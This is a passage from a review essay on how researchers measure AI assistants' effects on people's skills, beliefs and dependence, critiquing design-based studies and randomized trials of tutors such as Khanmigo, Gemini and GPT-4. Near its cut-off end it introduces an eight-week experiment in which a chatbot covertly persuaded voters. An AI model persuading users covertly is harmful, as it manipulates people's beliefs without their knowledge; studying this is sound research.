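The simplest remedy is to pin the version, so that the assistant uses one fixed model throughout a cycle. This removes the largest source of change, but the researchers must also freeze the written instructions that steer the model, the documents it can search and any filters on its answers. Suppliers eventually retire old versions. The agency could keep a model indefinitely by running it on its own computers, but it would have to maintain the model and perhaps accept a weaker one. A pinned assistant also falls behind what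 caseworkers can use at home, and by the time the study ends its results may describe a product that nobody would choose.

Repeated reference tasks take less work. Every week the researchers could give the assistant the same 200 closed claims, with no caseworker involved, and record its decisions and explanations. They should run each claim several times, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. They should also compare results on individual claims, because the total can hide changes. An assistant might get 160 of the 200 right both before and after an update, yet fail on 15 claims it used to get right and succeed on 15 it used to get wrong. Reference tasks can show that the assistant changed, and roughly how, but not how the change affected people.

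To measure that, the researchers need some offices to keep the old model while others move to the new one. Suppose they divide the 24 offices with the assistant into four groups of six for the second cycle. The table gives the average rise in unassisted accuracy over that cycle.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Original drafting screen | 2 points | 4 points |
| Redesigned drafting screen | 3 points | 7 points |

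If the groups are otherwise alike, the redesign alone adds 1 point and the new model alone adds 2. Together they add 5, so 2 of those come from the combination. Perhaps the new screen highlights differences between the drafts, which helps most when the model explains them well. A team that changed both at once would have seen a rise of 7 points and might have credited the new screen.

This design gives imprecise estimates. If rises again vary between offices with a standard deviation of 4 points, comparing two groups of six offices would have a margin of error of about 5 points either way, larger than most of the differences in the table. The agency would also have to support two models at once, and caseworkers who transfer between offices would carry habits from one version to the other. If researchers used a lottery to decide which offices switch first, they would be adding a randomized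 trial to the study.

Researchers can also choose a question whose answer will outlast the model. Hoadley and Campos say that work on multimedia made progress once researchers turned from media formats to how people process information, although the new findings were harder to apply in design. A finding such as "people learn from comparing their own decision with another" may remain true after a model is withdrawn, whereas "this assistant raises accuracy by 2 points" probably won't.

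### The causal claims that hold up

A design-based study can give strong evidence about why a design fails in use. Suppose caseworkers write token drafts whenever their weekly target for closed claims is high. The team persuades a supervisor to lower the target, and within days the caseworkers are writing real drafts. When head office restores the target, they go back to token ones. Even without a comparison group, this is fairly convincing evidence that the target was the cause, because the behaviour changed quickly and then changed back. Such a test is rarely possible for skills, beliefs and dependence, because they develop over months and removing the assistant for a week will not undo what someone has learned or forgotten.

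The method is also good at showing how an effect arises. Sandoval says it aims to find out how the parts of a design work together, and Campanella and Penuel say the causal questions it can answer are about the role of tools and practices in supporting particular kinds of learning. If the researchers at the agency traced a caseworker's better grasp of the rules on student grants to a series of disagreements with the assistant, and found the same sequence in offices with very different workloads, they would have good grounds for saying that comparing drafts can teach people rules, and for explaining what hinders that learning.

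The researchers would have much weaker grounds for telling the director how many points the assistant adds on average. The few offices they observe closely are not a representative sample of the agency, and the people who use the assistant as intended may already have been better at the job. Most importantly, the average effect depends on what these caseworkers would have scored without the assistant, and even detailed observations of how they used it can't show that.

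## Design-based studies of AI assistants

Most iterative studies of AI assistants take place in schools and universities, where teachers want a tool that helps students without doing the work for them. These studies describe in detail how people use an assistant, and sometimes how they avoid it, but contain much less evidence about what people can do later without it.

### A partner that asks questions

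In *Fluency Without Evidence*, Zahra, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a "teaching partner" that students set up by pasting a long instruction into an ordinary chatbot. The team drew a conjecture map with three design features: students must state and justify a position before they consult the partner, the partner may reply only with questions, not answers, and it presents itself as a statistical system with no special authority. These features should lead students to treat the partner as a "co-thinker" whose claims they weigh against the evidence. This should in turn improve their critical thinking, their awareness of their own thinking, and their ability to understand and judge AI systems (AI literacy).

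*Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (Zahra, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the first cycle of a design-based study, run in spring 2025 in an undergraduate statistics course. Fourteen students used ChatGPT in weekly practice sessions and homework, and handed in their chat logs with their work. The researchers analysed 442 messages. A few students simply asked for answers. Most often, students pasted in a finished draft and asked whether it was right. In a smaller share of conversations they raised problems of their own, such as how someone who doesn't know what a confidence interval is might misread one.

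The team revised the course twice during the semester. Practice sessions began to cover the kind of problem that would appear in the next assignment, and instructors stressed more often that the student's reasoning mattered more than the chatbot's output. The mix of messages stayed much the same across all seven assignments, so there is no sign that either revision changed what students asked for. The team also found that the chatbot's replies were part of the cause. They often ended with a question such as "Does that make sense?", and students typed a short yes and moved on. The researchers are considering instructing the chatbot to end with open questions.

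The second cycle began in spring 2026 in four graduate courses on research methods. Two of them returned neither matched surveys nor conversation records, so the results come from a doctoral course in hospitality and tourism and a course in educational data science. Of the 26 students in these courses, 20 agreed to take part. Losing half the courses could bias the results, because instructors who didn't follow the plan for collecting data may not have followed the teaching design either.

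The team also changed its measure of critical thinking between cycles. The first cycle used the Watson-Glaser appraisal, a standard reasoning test with right and wrong answers. In the second, students rated their own reasoning and open-mindedness on a 13-item scale. The critical thinking results therefore can't be compared across the two cycles.

Self-rated AI literacy is easier to compare because both cycles used the same questionnaire, scored out of 340. Adding up the published averages for its nine parts gives a rise of about 84 points in the first cycle and about 25 in the second. The second version might have taught less about AI, but its students were older, studied different subjects and started with a higher average (204, compared with 192). Without comparison groups, it is unclear how much of the gap came from the design.

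### Whether performance really stayed flat

The table shows the main results of the second cycle. The number of correct answers in the last row follows from the published averages for each question.

| Measure | Type | Students | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (0–340) | Self-rated | 18 | 204.0 | 228.7 |
| Critical thinking (13–65) | Self-rated | 19 | 55.2 | 57.1 |
| Metacognition, or awareness of one's own thinking (19–95) | Self-rated | 19 | 76.2 | 76.7 |
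| Three questions on course content | Right or wrong | 11 | 27 of 33 correct | 31 of 33 correct |

Only the rise in AI literacy was statistically reliable. Zahra and colleagues conclude that only self-reported measures changed, while "every measure of demonstrated performance was flat". They suggest that students may have gained confidence but not ability.

This reading does not fit the team's own measures, because what changed and what didn't do not divide into self-report and performance. According to the methods section, the critical thinking and metacognition scales also asked students to rate themselves, although the results section reports them as demonstrated performance. Two of the three self-rated totals therefore stayed flat.

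The only scored evidence is three questions answered by 11 students in one course. They gave four more correct answers at the end than at the start. The gain could easily be chance, but it is hardly evidence that performance failed to rise. The students also had little room to improve, since all of them had answered one question correctly before the course.

The study was too small to show that critical thinking stayed the same. With 19 students, it had at least an 80% chance of detecting an average change only if that change was about 3.7 points or more on the critical thinking scale (0.67 standard deviations of the students' individual changes). Scores rose by an average of 1.95 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.7 to 4.6, so the true change could have been a slight fall or a worthwhile gain. Zahra and colleagues acknowledge that the results are uninformative about small or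 moderate changes, which undercuts their conclusion.

They also consider another explanation that fits at least as well, that students improved at what they had practised while their broader habits of thought changed little. Students heard all semester that the partner was a statistical model, and understanding AI was the only part of the AI literacy scale that rose reliably when considered separately. In the data science course, students also rated themselves higher on five skills that the course covered, including drawing charts with code and judging code written by AI, which may partly reflect real learning.

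The first cycle better supports the team's interpretation. Self-rated AI literacy rose on eight of nine parts of the scale, or seven after correction for the number of tests, and students felt more confident about every statistical topic on the questionnaire. No part of the Watson-Glaser test changed reliably. The average percentile for drawing conclusions fell from 44.4 to 36.7, while the average for recognizing assumptions rose from 32.7 to 36.5. The self-ratings and the scored test did diverge in this cycle, although 14 students are too few to rule out a moderate change in test scores in either direction.

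Even so, the self-ratings and the test covered different abilities. Someone can learn statistics in a semester without getting better at general reasoning. Zahra and colleagues describe the confidence ratings as gains in "domain learning", but they never tested the students' statistics. To show that an assistant makes people overconfident, a study would have to ask them to rate a skill and then test that skill.

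### What the conversations revealed

The conversation records from the second cycle are more informative than the scales. Students ignored about a quarter of the partner's 448 requests for a response, usually by asking something unrelated. In the tourism course, several students typed in identical questions, evidently working through a list from the instructor, and the partner went along with each change of subject. One student told it "I understand in each section you will have questions and its never ending".

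Other students used the partner as the team had hoped. One kept answering, questioning and challenging it through all five assignments. Another wrote that a question was "making me uncomfortable in a useful way", then recognized an urge to keep adding variables until a failed explanation worked. The researchers found such passages by looking for explicit wording, so they can't say how common these changes of mind were.

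A final score could not distinguish the student who argued with the partner from the one who pasted in questions and ignored its replies. If students ignore the partner because they have a list to finish, the team should rewrite the assignment for the next version, since better questions from the partner would probably achieve little. In conjecture-map terms, the design conjecture partly failed because the features did not reliably produce the intended behaviour. Zahra and colleagues accept that the link from co-thinking to better reasoning remains untested.

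Some of the other process evidence is weaker than it looks. Only 25.5% of student messages explicitly stated a position, which the team cites as a reason to build a system that won't proceed until the student has entered one. But 25.5% of 529 messages is about 135, or nearly two for each of the 75 conversations, and the design required only one, at the start. The share of conversations that opened with a position would be a better measure. Requiring one might still help, although students could type a few words to get past the requirement, like the hypothetical caseworkers with their token drafts.

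Missing or incomplete records were also a problem, affecting 29 of the 104 submissions (28%). Nine had no retrievable content, mostly because students had sent private links, and 20 were pasted extracts that did not show who had written what. Several extracts contained only the AI's replies, which may mean that students saw the conversation as a product to hand in. However, all 20 extracts came from the data science course, so that course's instructions could also explain them.

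The researchers want future versions of the system to record conversations automatically. They have already begun another phase with two instructors, who receive explicit guidance and redesigned assignments, and this time the researchers will score learning objectively. *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* (2025) describes a planned workshop on studies of this kind, in which participants similarly decide what data to log, how and when, while they are still sketching the tool.

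### Writing tutors and the students who avoided them

*Incorporating generative AI into a writing-intensive undergraduate course without off-loading learning* (Tate, Harnick-Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) describes a year of work on PapyrusAI, a writing tutor for engineering students at the University of California, Irvine. Each cycle lasted one academic quarter. In autumn 2023, the lead instructor gave students ready-made prompts for the free version of ChatGPT. In winter, the same instructor tried a first version of PapyrusAI, which asks questions and is instructed not to simply write for the student. Three more instructors joined in spring.

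The team revised its teaching as well as the software. At first it taught students to write effective prompts. It later recommended a "good enough" first prompt followed by repeated requests for changes, because students needed explicit encouragement to question what the AI gave them. In spring it also began advising students to think before turning to the AI. As the underlying models improved, students came across fewer obvious errors, so instructors had to look for examples to convince them that checking was necessary.

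Some students did not want to spend time answering PapyrusAI's questions, so they stopped using it or went to ChatGPT. Others skipped it at certain points to avoid writing a reflection on how they had used it. Weaker writers often got little from the tutor because they didn't know what was wrong with their writing or what to ask. One instructor worried that they remained "poor writers with prompts". An average score would hide this problem if stronger writers improved enough to raise the average. Comparing regular users with those who left would not measure the tutor's effect, because the students who stayed may have been more willing to work at their writing.

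Tate and colleagues present "think first" as an emerging best practice, but they did not test whether it made anyone a better writer. They initially defined best practices as efficient, repeatable and, according to existing research on writing, likely to help. Their evidence came from interviews, class observations and samples of work. *Beginning with the end in mind* reports on two years of the project, during which instructors used the tool in widely varying ways. *From Adoption to Adaptation* studied a custom-built writing tutor with eight middle-school teachers and more than 500 students. It found that teachers' needs for training and new materials changed as their classes got used to AI.

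*Fine-Tuning the Educational Design Process* covers the longest project, which lasted three years. It describes a writing tutor used in universities and schools, and analyses more than 100 decisions about its design. The researchers drew on interviews, focus groups, observations and design documents. They separated decisions based on values from those forced by constraints, and found that people's perceptions of the technology changed quickly. They also discuss how designers can use the technology's weaknesses.

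Three years would be long enough to study slow changes in students' writing, but the analysis follows the tool's development rather than particular students. A dated history of design decisions could still help a study that followed students, because researchers could check which version of the tool each student had used.

CyberScholar gives feedback based on the teacher's own marking criteria. *The Impact of AI-Driven Tools on Student Writing Development* (Zheldibayeva, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reports one of six trials, and the team improved the prototype after each one. Six of the 23 students in an English class wrote 200 words, revised them after AI feedback, and received a second round of feedback before the teacher marked the final version. Comparing the drafts can show whether a piece of writing improved with the AI's help, but not whether the students would write the next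 piece better without it.

Kalantzis and colleagues (2025) describe trials of the same tool in four schools. *Generative AI Feedback, English Writing and Teacher Rubrics* (2026) extends the work to five schools over a semester. The paper also describes a report that combines keystrokes and timings with AI analysis to judge whether the AI is extending or replacing a student's thinking. This could help teachers notice a problem during the semester, but only an unassisted test would show whether a student who appeared to be thinking had kept the skill.

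### Seven weeks with 21 teachers

In *AI as a Teaching Partner*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2025) report a larger pilot in Washington State. Twenty-one teachers tried a platform called Colleague AI with more than 600 students aged roughly 11 to 18. The platform included a discussion partner that teachers could instruct, an open-ended tutor, a tool for marking work, and summaries of what students had asked. Teachers met the researchers every week, planned lessons with the tools and reported what happened.

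Their comments led to several changes during the project. The researchers renamed the discussion partner from "AI Discussion" to "Teaching Aide" because teachers described it as an assistant or learning partner. They rewrote the tutor's instructions so that the tutor relied more on questions. They also added two suggested next steps after each of the tutor's replies, which students could click instead of writing their own message.

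The evidence about learning comes from teachers' impressions, as nobody tested the students. Eighteen teachers reported on the discussion partner. In 35% of responses they said it had helped students learn, in 62% they described mixed results and in 3% they saw no benefit. Classes that used it more often generally seemed more engaged, but Liu and colleagues point out that teachers may have kept using it where it was already going well. Four of the nine authors work for the company behind the platform, so this is also a case of designers evaluating their own design.

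Whether students use AI feedback to revise their work seems to depend heavily on how the teacher sets the task. In the activity logs, on average, 8.7% of students submitted a piece of work more than once. The figure was 66.7% in one classroom, where the teacher had asked students to submit a first draft to the AI and use its feedback in a final version. Students in other classrooms also had access to the feedback, but few used it to revise and resubmit.

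Teachers also caught an error in the platform's automated summaries because they knew the students. Some curious students spent their conversations testing what the AI could do, and the summaries tended to wrongly describe them as less engaged and in need of academic help.

Even the number of users is uncertain. The original report says that 18 teachers used the discussion partner in 21 classrooms with up to 600 students. *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* (2026), a later paper on the same pilot, counts 16 teachers, 39 classrooms and 878 students.

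### Programming tutors and an online course

*Tutor, Not Solver* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes PeteChat, an AI tutor for students learning Python. The project ran in four phases from summer 2024 to spring 2026. The team first built a tutor from course materials and an open model. They then released it to a class, with no restrictions on giving answers, to see how students behaved. They analysed 284 messages from autumn 2025, half of them written by students.

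Students asked directly for a solution in 7% of their messages. They tested the tutor's limits in 13% of messages overall and 22% of those sent while doing homework. Only two messages contained an evaluation of the student's own work. The team responded by limiting homework answers, putting hints before solutions, and adding prompts to set goals and short questions for reflection. It extended the redesigned tutor to more courses in spring 2026, but the paper reports no results from that version.

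The team also cites the fact that no student used a hint, which is unsurprising because the original tutor was not yet designed to offer hints first. With the new version, students' messages will contain more reflection if the tutor keeps asking for it, but this may only show that they answer when asked. The researchers would need to see whether students also check their own code when the tutor is absent.

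*Towards SocratiCode* (2026) describes another programming tutor, this one for school students. Over four weeks, researchers refined its prompts using daily surveys and weekly discussions. Students said what they had understood, what had confused them and whether the latest version was more helpful than the one earlier that week. Such answers are useful for finding confusing explanations, but they are poor evidence of learning, since students may give higher ratings simply because they have become used to the tool.

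*Designing Human-GenAI Interaction for cMOOC Discussion Facilitation* (2026) describes a five-week, two-cycle study of an AI that drafted replies in an online course built around participants' own discussions. A human reviewed the drafts before anyone else saw them. Researchers spent the first two weeks working out which replies to publish. In the remaining three, they compared interactions with and without the AI, looking for signs of social connection and shared reasoning. Because the workflow selected which contributions the AI would answer, any difference might reflect the kind of contribution chosen rather than the AI's effect.

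### Knowledge work and software teams

*Working Through Representation* (2026) comes closer to evaluating people at work. It followed experienced users of AI agents, which are assistants that can carry out multi-step tasks, for three months as they used a new workspace called MalleableSpace for projects they chose. The researchers revised the workspace in response to feedback and, in two stages, let participants connect the agents they already used. All the participants stayed until the end, and they created 43 workspaces in total, between 3 and 11 each.

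This arrangement has an advantage over most classroom studies because the same people did their own work throughout and could describe how their habits developed. But the workspace also changed during the study, which makes it hard to separate the effects of growing skill from those of a better tool. The participants already used agents every day before the study, so any dependence could have started earlier. The researchers also paid for the participants' agent subscriptions, which removed one reason to stop using agents.

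*Learning from Past Mistakes* (2026) reports a project inside a software company, where the researcher worked as a consultant. Over several rounds, the researcher used AI to analyse past defects and their fixes to help prevent new ones. The paper calls its method action research, which is closely related to design-based research. In action research, a researcher works with an organization to solve one of its problems. An evaluation of how the project affected the engineers would also have to test whether they became better or worse at diagnosing defects themselves.

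### How many measured a lasting effect

These studies describe about ten projects, counting several papers on one tool as a single project. Only the teaching-partner project clearly measured skill without the assistant. It used a reasoning test, which 14 students presumably took without ChatGPT, and three questions, which 11 students answered. No project appears to have measured changes in people's beliefs about the world, and none measured dependence by taking the assistant away or by asking whether people found it hard to stop using it.

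Few of these studies lasted long enough for slow effects to appear. A US university semester is usually about 15 weeks, so the two teaching-partner cycles and the five-school CyberScholar study ran for slightly more than three months. The MalleableSpace study lasted three months. None of the studies reports testing the same users again after a semester, and projects that lasted for years mostly worked with new students in each cycle.

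Without such tests, the teams cannot settle how much effort an assistant should demand, the main point on which their designs differ. Zahra and colleagues want to make students state a position before they can continue. Tate and colleagues designed PapyrusAI to require effort and found that some students turned to other tools. Liu and colleagues reduced effort by offering students a next step to click. Each team responded reasonably to what it had seen in class. A demanding tutor may preserve more skill among those who use it, yet do less good overall if many students switch to a chatbot that writes the essay for them. To find out, researchers would have to test everyone who was offered each version, including those who stopped using it, months later and without any assistant.

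## Randomized trials of skills

A two-year trial came close to this by testing students every term, whether or not they used the tutor. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports the trial, which took place in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The students were behind in mathematics and already had a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, a website with exercises and videos, and its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The other grades kept their usual sessions. This gave 53 clusters, each one grade in one school. Khanmigo withholds answers and responds with hints and questions.

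### Two years with Khanmigo

The programme raised scores on the district's regular mathematics test by about 0.06 SD over a school year, and by about 0.08 SD in the second year. These estimates are uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the two-year average of about −0.01 to 0.13. Students practised more in the second year, when the gain was larger, but the difference in gains could easily be chance.

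These are intent-to-treat effects, so they include students who had stopped attending the sessions. By the last term, 40% of the sample had left, typically because their scores had improved. Dropping them would have hidden some of the programme's success, because students it had helped to catch up would be missing from the results. Consistent with this, among students still attending, those in the Khanmigo grades had started the term with lower scores than those in the other grades, while in the full sample the two groups had started at about the same level. Oreopoulos and Low estimate an effect of 0.14 SD for a student who took part throughout the second year.

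The researchers also had a record of every message that 563 students sent to Khanmigo in the second year. Almost all (96%) tried it, but most used it sparingly. The median student sent it a message on a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions that contained a mistake, where a session runs from the start of one exercise to the start of the next.

| Type of message | Share | Example (paraphrased by the researchers) |
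|---|---|---|
| Bare answer to one of Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% | "6 x 8" |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% | "Help me check my answer" |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% | "what is perpendicular?" |
| Minimal reply or request for the answer | 12.6% | "idk" |
| Off-task | 9.3% | "say a joke" |

The bare answers are hard to interpret because Khanmigo constantly asks questions. A student who types only a number may be making little effort or doing what the tutor asked.

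The trial cannot separate the effect of the tutor from that of the practice software. Besides the tutor, students in the Khanmigo grades got exercises matched to their latest test scores, a requirement to master each skill, and a more uniform routine. At 14 of the 18 schools, the other grades used different practice programs in at least some of their sessions, so they were not a software-free comparison. Isolating Khanmigo's effect would have required a third group that used Khan Academy without it.

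Oreopoulos and Low think most of the gain came from the practice. The gain per hour was within the range that an earlier study had found for Khan Academy alone. Among students with Khanmigo, those who mastered more skills each week improved more, but those who chatted more did not, once the researchers had adjusted for skills mastered. This result is weak evidence against the tutor, because if chatting helps students master skills, the adjustment removes that benefit. Students may also chat more when they are struggling. The low use of the tutor is a better reason to doubt that it contributed much.

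### What an iterative study might have caught

For most of the trial, students had to click an icon or a suggested prompt to get help from Khanmigo. On January 29, 2026, well into the second year, Khan Academy made the tutor open by default shortly after the page loaded. Students did not use it detectably more or less often afterward, according to the message records. A larger redesign, which activates Khanmigo throughout practice, reached school districts after the trial's sessions had ended. According to Oreopoulos and Low, Khan Academy explained that students had not been seeking the tutor's help on their own, and its leaders acknowledged that for most students Khanmigo had been "a non-event".

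A design-based study might have found this much sooner. In the trial's first winter, students with Khanmigo were already averaging only 1.6 chats a week. A team working in cycles could have checked after a few weeks how often students messaged the tutor after a mistake, then watched students and asked them why they hadn't sought help. Some might not have known what to ask, while others might have wanted to finish quickly or preferred to ask the teacher, and each reason calls for a different change. The team could also have opened the tutor by default in a few classrooms in the first autumn. If that had made no difference there either, the team would have had more than a year to try something else, such as having the tutor start a conversation after every mistake.

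In conjecture-map terms, the design conjecture failed because putting a tutor one click away did not lead students to discuss their mistakes with it. The theoretical conjecture, that such discussion improves students' mathematics, remained largely untested.

The redesign could increase use without improving learning. A tutor that opens automatically will probably receive more messages, but many could be "idk". Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment on a reading platform in which encouragement from human tutors increased children's use of the software but not their achievement. An iterative study that stopped once students were using the tutor would have solved the problem of low use, but the randomized comparison would still be necessary to show whether they learned more mathematics.

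### When a chatbot gives the answers

Khanmigo's designers made it withhold answers out of concern that a chatbot would do students' work for them. The best-known evidence for this concern comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which appeared in a journal in 2025. The trial took place in autumn 2023 and used GPT-4, which is now outdated.

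PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes a trial with nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms at a Turkish high school. The students had four 90-minute sessions, covering about 15% of the semester's mathematics. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third used GPT Tutor. According to Knowledge at Wharton, GPT Tutor drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers.

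The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that during practice, students using GPT Base did 48% better than the control group, and those using GPT Tutor did 127% better. On the exam without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group, while the GPT Tutor group largely avoided this loss. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students had used GPT-4 as a "crutch".

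Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) point out in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* that students with GPT Tutor did no better on the exam than those with no AI, even though they had done much better during practice. They suggest that the students may have lost interest once they realized the tutor wouldn't give them the answers.

The trial is strong evidence that performance with an assistant can be a poor guide to what people have learned. It is much weaker evidence about lasting effects, because the exam came minutes after the practice. Students probably learned less from the session than they would have learned from a textbook; the 17% loss does not mean that they forgot mathematics they already knew. If they learned less in every lesson for a year, the gap could become large, or it could shrink if they realized that they were failing exams and changed how they used the chatbot, and four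 sessions are too few to show which would happen.

The trial also cannot show which part of GPT Tutor prevented the harm. Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor withheld answers and used material from teachers, and either difference could have been responsible.

### The same software with and without AI

Oreopoulos and colleagues isolated the effect of the AI tutor in an experiment with more than 6,000 students in the same Tennessee district. In March 2026, students spent one class period on NUMI, a mathematics practice platform built for research. Everyone had the same videos and exercises. After a mistake, students without AI saw a worked solution, while those with AI could also get hints and a step-by-step conversation about the problem.

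The researchers also randomly assigned half the students to a "mastery" rule, under which they had to get three answers in a row right before moving on. They expected the tutor to work better under this rule, since a student who has to solve the next problem alone has a reason to understand the last one. They randomly chose which of two topics each student practised, then tested both topics about a week later so they could tell what students had learned from the practice itself.

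Under the mastery rule, students with the AI tutor got the next attempt after a mistake right 8.5 percentage points more often, but they took almost three minutes longer to reach a correct answer. This comparison is not fully random, because it includes only students who made a mistake, and the tutor affected who did.

The results a week later were less clear. Under the mastery rule, 40.2% of students with AI correctly answered the question on the first exercise they had practised, compared with 37.0% of those without AI. If the tutor had no effect, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 6 or 7 times in 100 (p = 0.065). This was also the most favourable of several comparisons, and without the mastery rule the tutor made almost no difference. Still, the gap is not trivial for one lesson, because practising that exercise without AI or the mastery rule improved results by only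 about 4 points.

Among students without AI, the mastery rule raised the share who got three in a row right on the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points, but students under the rule did no better on the test a week later. A design-based team that looked only at practice results would have considered the rule a success, and any team that measures success inside its own product runs the same risk.

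NUMI is also the closest evidence on Khanmigo's redesign, because its tutor stepped in after mistakes without waiting for students to ask. In a single lesson, about 42% of the students who had both AI and the mastery rule typed at least one substantive message about mathematics, so a tutor that starts the conversation can get many students to respond. The lasting benefit of one lesson looks small at best, though, and nobody knows whether that benefit would build up over a year or whether students would learn to click through the tutor's questions.

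### Nine weeks with Gemini in Sierra Leone

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a much larger effect from a trial of the company's assistant, Gemini, in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. The trial ran from October to December 2025 and enrolled 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms. The researchers randomly assigned half the classrooms to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature, which mostly asks questions, in half of their lessons. The other classrooms continued with ordinary teaching. An outside company wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini.

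Scores rose by 0.258 SD more in the Gemini classrooms (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488), enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Google equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. A nine-week gain can equal that much because typical progress in these countries is slow. Scores in the trial's control classrooms barely changed.

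Students used the AI far more than in Tennessee. Using Gemini was the main activity of the lesson, and classes averaged about 15 hours with it in nine weeks. The Tennessee students averaged about 11 hours on Khan Academy in the entire second year and spent most of that time without consulting the tutor. The comparison also differed, because most of the Tennessee schools already used practice software with students in the control grades. Either difference could help explain the larger effect.

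Some of the gain may also have come from the planned lessons and pair work. Teachers in the Gemini classrooms set learning objectives, wrote opening prompts, put students in pairs with one device, and led a discussion at the end. Google says the intervention was not just a technological fix. All the teachers had the same training, but only those in the Gemini classrooms were asked to teach this way.

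Gains varied widely between students. A student who started one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45 SD, compared with about 0.06 SD for a student who started one below it. Google's appendix also shows an effect of about 0.35 SD in grade 8 and a loss of 0.08 SD in grade 7. The grade 7 loss is uncertain because it comes from only 16 classrooms, but a sensible next step would be a cycle of observation in those classrooms to learn why the students did not benefit. The answer would matter to anyone planning to use Gemini with younger students.

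Google also replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro on November 18, during the trial. The researchers chose to allow this because ordinary classrooms would get the update as well. The comparison remains fair, since the control classrooms were studying over the same weeks, but the result is an average for two models. Google reports no later test, so it is unclear how much of the gain lasted.

### Bundled treatments and low use

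The Tennessee and Sierra Leone trials both tested a bundle. The bundle's overall effect may be all a school needs to know before deciding whether to buy the whole programme, but a designer who wants to improve the tutor needs to know whether the tutor contributed anything. NUMI tested this by giving the comparison group everything except the AI. Such a comparison is harder to include in a long trial. If Oreopoulos and Low had divided their 53 clusters into three groups, each comparison would have been less precise, and their estimate was already close to the limit of what the trial could detect.

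Results from different trials are also hard to combine because the trials compare AI tutors with different alternatives. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, note that these have included active classroom teaching, note-taking and, on the British mathematics platform Eedi, pre-written hints and human tutors. The same AI tutor might therefore do better than pre-written hints in one trial and worse than a good teacher in another.

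Low use makes effects harder to detect. Suppose an assistant raises skill by 0.15 SD in people who use it, but only a third of the people assigned to it use it. The intent-to-treat effect is then 0.05 SD. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so this trial would need nine times as many participants as one in which everyone used the assistant.

Researchers often estimate a tool's effect on the people who used it by scaling up the average effect across everyone assigned to it, which assumes that the others gained nothing. Google used this method to estimate that completing the requested 12 hours with Gemini raised scores by 0.380 SD. If the 31% of students who fell short of 12 hours also benefited, for example from ten hours of use, that estimate is too high. The intent-to-treat effect of 0.258 SD, which is the average across all students assigned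 to Gemini, doesn't depend on this assumption.

### Control groups that will not go without AI

A trial can measure the effect of having an assistant only if some people do without one. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that this had become difficult among software developers. In early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task that experienced developers submitted from their own projects. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR began a new experiment that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, but concluded in February 2026 that the new results were unreliable.

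More developers now declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks they did not want to do without it. One wrote of avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were assigned to do them without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse, but METR thinks the main reason was that developers expected more from AI.

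Withheld tasks can distort the result. Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI would save 10% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40. The average saving is 26%. If the developer holds back half of the 40, the measured average will be 20%. Random assignment cannot correct this, because the developer withheld the tasks before assignment.

In METR's raw estimates, AI reduced task time by 18% for developers from the first study and by 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR believes the true savings were probably larger. It is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, higher pay, and fixed tasks chosen by the researchers. It could also assign each developer to work either with AI or without it throughout. This would stop developers from picking tasks, but METR expects that even more of them would refuse to join.

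A trial of skills would face a harder version of the problem METR had when measuring speed. Switching AI on and off from task to task can't show whether months of use weaken a skill, because every developer gets the same mixture of work with and without AI. Some people would therefore have to work without AI for months. Those who refuse may be the ones who find it hardest to work without AI, as in the abstinence experiment by Zhao and colleagues, so the trial would tend to lose the people most likely to have become dependent.

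Single-session experiments avoid most of this. Contractor and Reyes kept some students away from AI for about half an hour, as did Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*. Few people would refuse to go without AI for that long.

Schools can still keep an AI tutor out of a lesson, but they have less control over what students and teachers do outside it. The Tennessee researchers could not stop students in the control grades from using a chatbot at home. In Sierra Leone, one teacher said they had told students in other classes to be patient until their turn with Gemini came. Many teachers there taught classes both with and without Gemini. Google told them to use it only for the designated lessons, yet one said in a focus group that they prepared lesson notes with it "almost every blessed day". Google's monitors reported almost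 no spillover, but they usually stayed outside the classroom and could easily have missed a control lesson that a teacher had planned with Gemini. Any help that control students got from AI would make the measured effect too small.

Instead of having one group go without AI, researchers can give everyone an assistant and randomly vary its design, which people are more likely to accept. At the benefits agency, such a trial could compare an assistant that has staff draft first with the ordinary one, but it could not show whether both groups were losing skills they would have kept without AI.

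## Randomized trials of beliefs, loneliness and dependence

Most of the longer trials of beliefs, loneliness and dependence give all participants an assistant and compare different versions of it. One experiment instead paid regular users to stop using assistants.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez and colleagues ran the longest of these trials, a study of covert persuasion. They built a chatbot platform and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to an ordinary version of it. In August 2026 the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups.

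| Group | People | Chatbot for eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
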